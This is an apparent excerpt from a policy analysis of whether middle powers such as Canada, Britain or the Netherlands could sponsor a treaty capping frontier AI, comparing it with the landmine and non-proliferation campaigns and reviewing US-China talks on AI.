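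Leaders clearly want credit for acting on AI, and so far a call for testing and transparency has been enough to get them international headlines. That may change as more texts with mild measures are adopted. By late 1996 a government could no longer stand out by restricting landmines, because the amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already did that, so a government that wanted to lead had to back a ban. A leader who proposes a fifth text on AI testing and incident reports in 2027 will find it harder to look like a pioneer.

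### What a sponsor would risk

A cap would place little direct burden on most countries, because they have no company that could exceed it. Canada was in a similar position on landmines. The larger burdens would be indirect, because these countries depend on the United States for models, chips, investment and defence.

American companies supply the models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, foreign hospitals and banks that used them had no say. Britain has more to lose than most because its AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Jones thought this access was part of the reason Burnham wanted to stay aligned with Washington.

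Chips also give the American government leverage over other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using data centres in those countries, and nobody has linked it to the September call, which Singapore signed. But American officials could also use it to delay licences. Even countries trying to become more independent need American chips. For example, Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

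Brookings expects that Washington might respond to a coalition of middle powers developing its own AI by attaching conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, imposing trade measures on semiconductors, or using security ties to discourage members. A coalition that sought to restrain American companies would presumably provoke at least as strong a reaction. A hint of this came in August, when Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was a new Chinese-led organisation that Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica, but the wording is broad enough to cover a treaty process. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter.

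The desire for economic growth also discourages governments from championing limits. American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and many governments want some of that money spent on data centres in their own countries. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion in public funds for large AI computing centres. A finance minister who has just funded such a centre is unlikely to welcome a foreign ministry's proposal to cap AI.

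These drawbacks are real, but governments may be overestimating them. The United States does not seem to have punished any of the 32 states that signed the September call, and its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the Paris meeting. The texts were mild, so this is weak evidence about how Washington would treat a demand for a limit. It would also be harder to retaliate against thirty governments than against one, so a sponsor has reason to assemble its core group before it names the rule in public, although Axworthy named the rule first.

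In the earlier cases, alliances best explain whether a government backed a ban. Norway gave up its cluster shells without endangering American protection, but refused to join the nuclear ban because joining would have endangered it. As armies adopt frontier AI, it is becoming harder for an American ally to limit it without the same risk. A NATO government would find it much easier to sponsor a limit on AI that let allies keep fighting alongside the Americans, as Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty does, than one that forbade any help to a developer outside the treaty.

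### Canada as a test case

Canada has the history and many of the motives to champion limits on frontier AI. It invented the method that campaigners want a government to copy. In his Davos speech, Mark Carney called on middle powers to act together. He also signed the September call at its launch, and his office published the Paris text as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Bengio, who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, works in Montreal. Cohere, Canada's best-known developer, signed the Paris call and does not compete to build the most powerful systems, so a cap on them would probably do it little harm.

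AI policy specialists discussed a middle-power coalition at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that several wanted Canada to lead one. One advocate, just back from California, said that people working on frontier models at the big American companies were very concerned about the pace of AI development, distrusted their own government and wanted "middle powers to step up to the plate". This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the appeals that AI workers signed in September.

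The sharpest case against came from an adviser at the same meeting, who said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser thought Canada lacked bargaining power and should build a coalition to get some, and complained that little had followed the Davos speech. The same week, at the G7 summit in France, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, as the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had proposed. If he accepts American leadership on AI, he is unlikely to organise a treaty on it that the United States opposes. The United States also buys most of Canada's exports, so Canada is among the countries it could hurt most easily.

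Axworthy's invitation to ban landmines went to governments that owned them, so each one that accepted had mines to destroy. A similar invitation from Carney on AI would have less immediate effect, because most of the governments that accepted would have nothing to switch off. But it could still produce an agreed text and a group of states committed to it, neither of which exists now.

On present evidence, Canada would be a good member of a core group but probably not a good leader. It has credibility and diplomats who know how to run a negotiation, but it needs partners with a larger market or with something chipmakers can't do without. Carney might be more willing to lead if relations with Washington got so bad that he had little left to protect.

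### A treaty without the United States and China

A landmine ban protects people wherever a member stops laying mines, but a catastrophe caused by one frontier model could reach every country.

Suppose that ten companies could cause such a catastrophe, each with an independent chance of 1 per cent a year, and that nine of them are American or Chinese. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.6 per cent. A cap that every country except the United States and China joined would remove one company and lower the chance to about 8.6 per cent, for members and outsiders alike. These figures are invented, but actual AI development is similarly concentrated. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

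Stigma has restrained some governments that have not joined the weapons treaties. It might also restrain AI companies, since they depend on customers and staff in many countries. But it would probably work too slowly if the companies are as close to AI that builds its own successor as Britain's institute fears.

Muhammad Amir, who wrote the Australian institute's article, thinks a pause has a more basic problem than membership, because each side would have to give up an advantage now in the mere hope that its rival is doing the same. He argues that inspectors can examine a centrifuge, but AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and talent spread across the world economy. He notes that within a year of American controls on advanced chips, a Chinese manufacturer was producing chips that the controls were meant to prevent. He would give up on stopping AI and focus on rules that each side has reason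 to follow whatever the other does, such as human authorisation for lethal force and emergency lines between capitals.

Amir's argument about verification is incomplete. Algorithms are hard to inspect, but training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft relies on tracking chips. The feasibility of a cap depends largely on whether inspectors could do this well enough for rivals to trust the result. The rules Amir prefers may also be less self-enforcing than he thinks. If every army had reason to keep a human in charge of lethal force, Russia would not have spent November resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons.

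He is more persuasive on what middle powers can do. They cannot enforce a pause, he writes, but they can convene talks, and draft and legitimise standards that two rivals would not propose to each other. Ireland offers a good precedent. It began pressing for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted its resolution unanimously in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the basis of that idea. Ireland had no nuclear weapons and no means of pressure, but both superpowers came to see its proposal as useful because they wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A text on AI would need to appeal to both the United States and China in a similar way. A rule that kept their companies from losing control of their own systems might do so, but one that froze an American lead would not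 appeal to China.

Middle powers could also use access to their markets as leverage. Macron wants companies to accept the Paris principles before they may sell, and Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. If Europe bought a fifth of a company's services, the company would accept a limit that cost it less than losing those sales. But conditions on market access apply only to what a company sells, so it could keep its most capable model for internal research, where it might be most dangerous, and sell Europeans an older one. To prevent this, European governments would have to make the sale of any product depend on how the company trains all its models, and find a way to check.

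The supply chain is the strongest source of leverage. European, Japanese and South Korean firms make the lithography machines, optics, memory and materials essential for producing advanced AI chips. The Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, signed both the September call and the Paris call. One of the states with the most influence over the growth of computing power is therefore already among the sympathetic governments. It may be what Finnemore and Sikkink call a critical state, even though it has no frontier developer.

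Brookings advises against using these inputs to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the kind of confrontation that middle powers should avoid. American export rules already cover some foreign equipment that contains American technology, so Washington could retaliate in kind. Withholding machines would also slow the production of future chips but leave existing ones running, which makes it better suited to enforcing a long-term cap than to stopping a particular training run. A government would probably withhold them only if it thought the danger was close.

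The Ottawa method partly applies to frontier AI. A coalition could agree on a definition, a threshold and a system of inspection without the great powers, and some of its members could impose consequences for ignoring them. But the agreement could not make the world much safer until the United States and China accepted it or something close to it.

### Trump, Xi and the "super intelligence" dialogue

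President Trump is publicly hostile to international limits on AI. He told the UN that his country would "only encourage" the technology and that the Justice Department would watch it closely. The same month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. His administration calls AI "super intelligence", so its officials' promises about super intelligence are usually about AI in general, not the systems that ControlAI wants to ban.

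Yet Trump has agreed to discuss the risks with China. After his September meeting with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

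On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

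Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries both accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's confirms it.

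The military understanding extends a November 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It restricts how armies use AI, but not what companies develop. No one has published a text, and the word "major" could exclude a great deal. In the same week as the understanding, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The administration seems to object less to human control than to accepting it from a multilateral forum.

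Sceptical analysts quoted in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* saw few concrete American gains from three meetings in one year. One of them, Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, said that China's aim was to drag things out and keep talking. A dialogue on AI could serve that aim well. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

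The dialogue gives a possible champion both an opportunity and an excuse to wait. If Washington and Beijing want something to sign, a well-prepared text on thresholds or verification might interest both governments, as the Irish proposal eventually did. But a cautious foreign minister can argue that smaller countries should first see what the two powers produce. That excuse would disappear if the talks collapsed. It would also disappear after a serious incident, particularly one that injured people and that investigators could trace to one developer, because voters would then ask their own government what it was doing.

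American politics might also shift. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and the new Congress could hold hearings or investigate AI companies. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Congress can complicate the administration's China policy but that Trump's preferences would still matter a lot. Congress and Trump are likely to have similar influence over AI policy.

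### Signs that a government has taken the role

Speeches will be a poor guide, since nearly every leader now gives them. More reliable signs would be these:

- A government publishes a draft that says what developers must not build or release, how inspectors would measure it, and what happens to a company that goes ahead anyway. Britain could put such a clause into its plans for the Manchester Compact, and Norway and Finland could fill in the thresholds that their call left blank.
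- It invites other governments to negotiate that draft by a fixed date, in a forum where neither the United States nor China can prevent the talks from starting.
- Its foreign ministry names a handful of partners and gives them work to do, such as writing the section on verification. The Netherlands, Japan or South Korea would be especially telling recruits because of what their companies supply to chipmakers.
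- It passes a law at home that lets a regulator stop a training run or a release. Britain could show this most convincingly, because Google DeepMind would have to obey.
- It accepts a loss for the sake of the rule. An American official might threaten to delay a chip licence, or a developer might cancel a data centre, and the government would hold its conference anyway.
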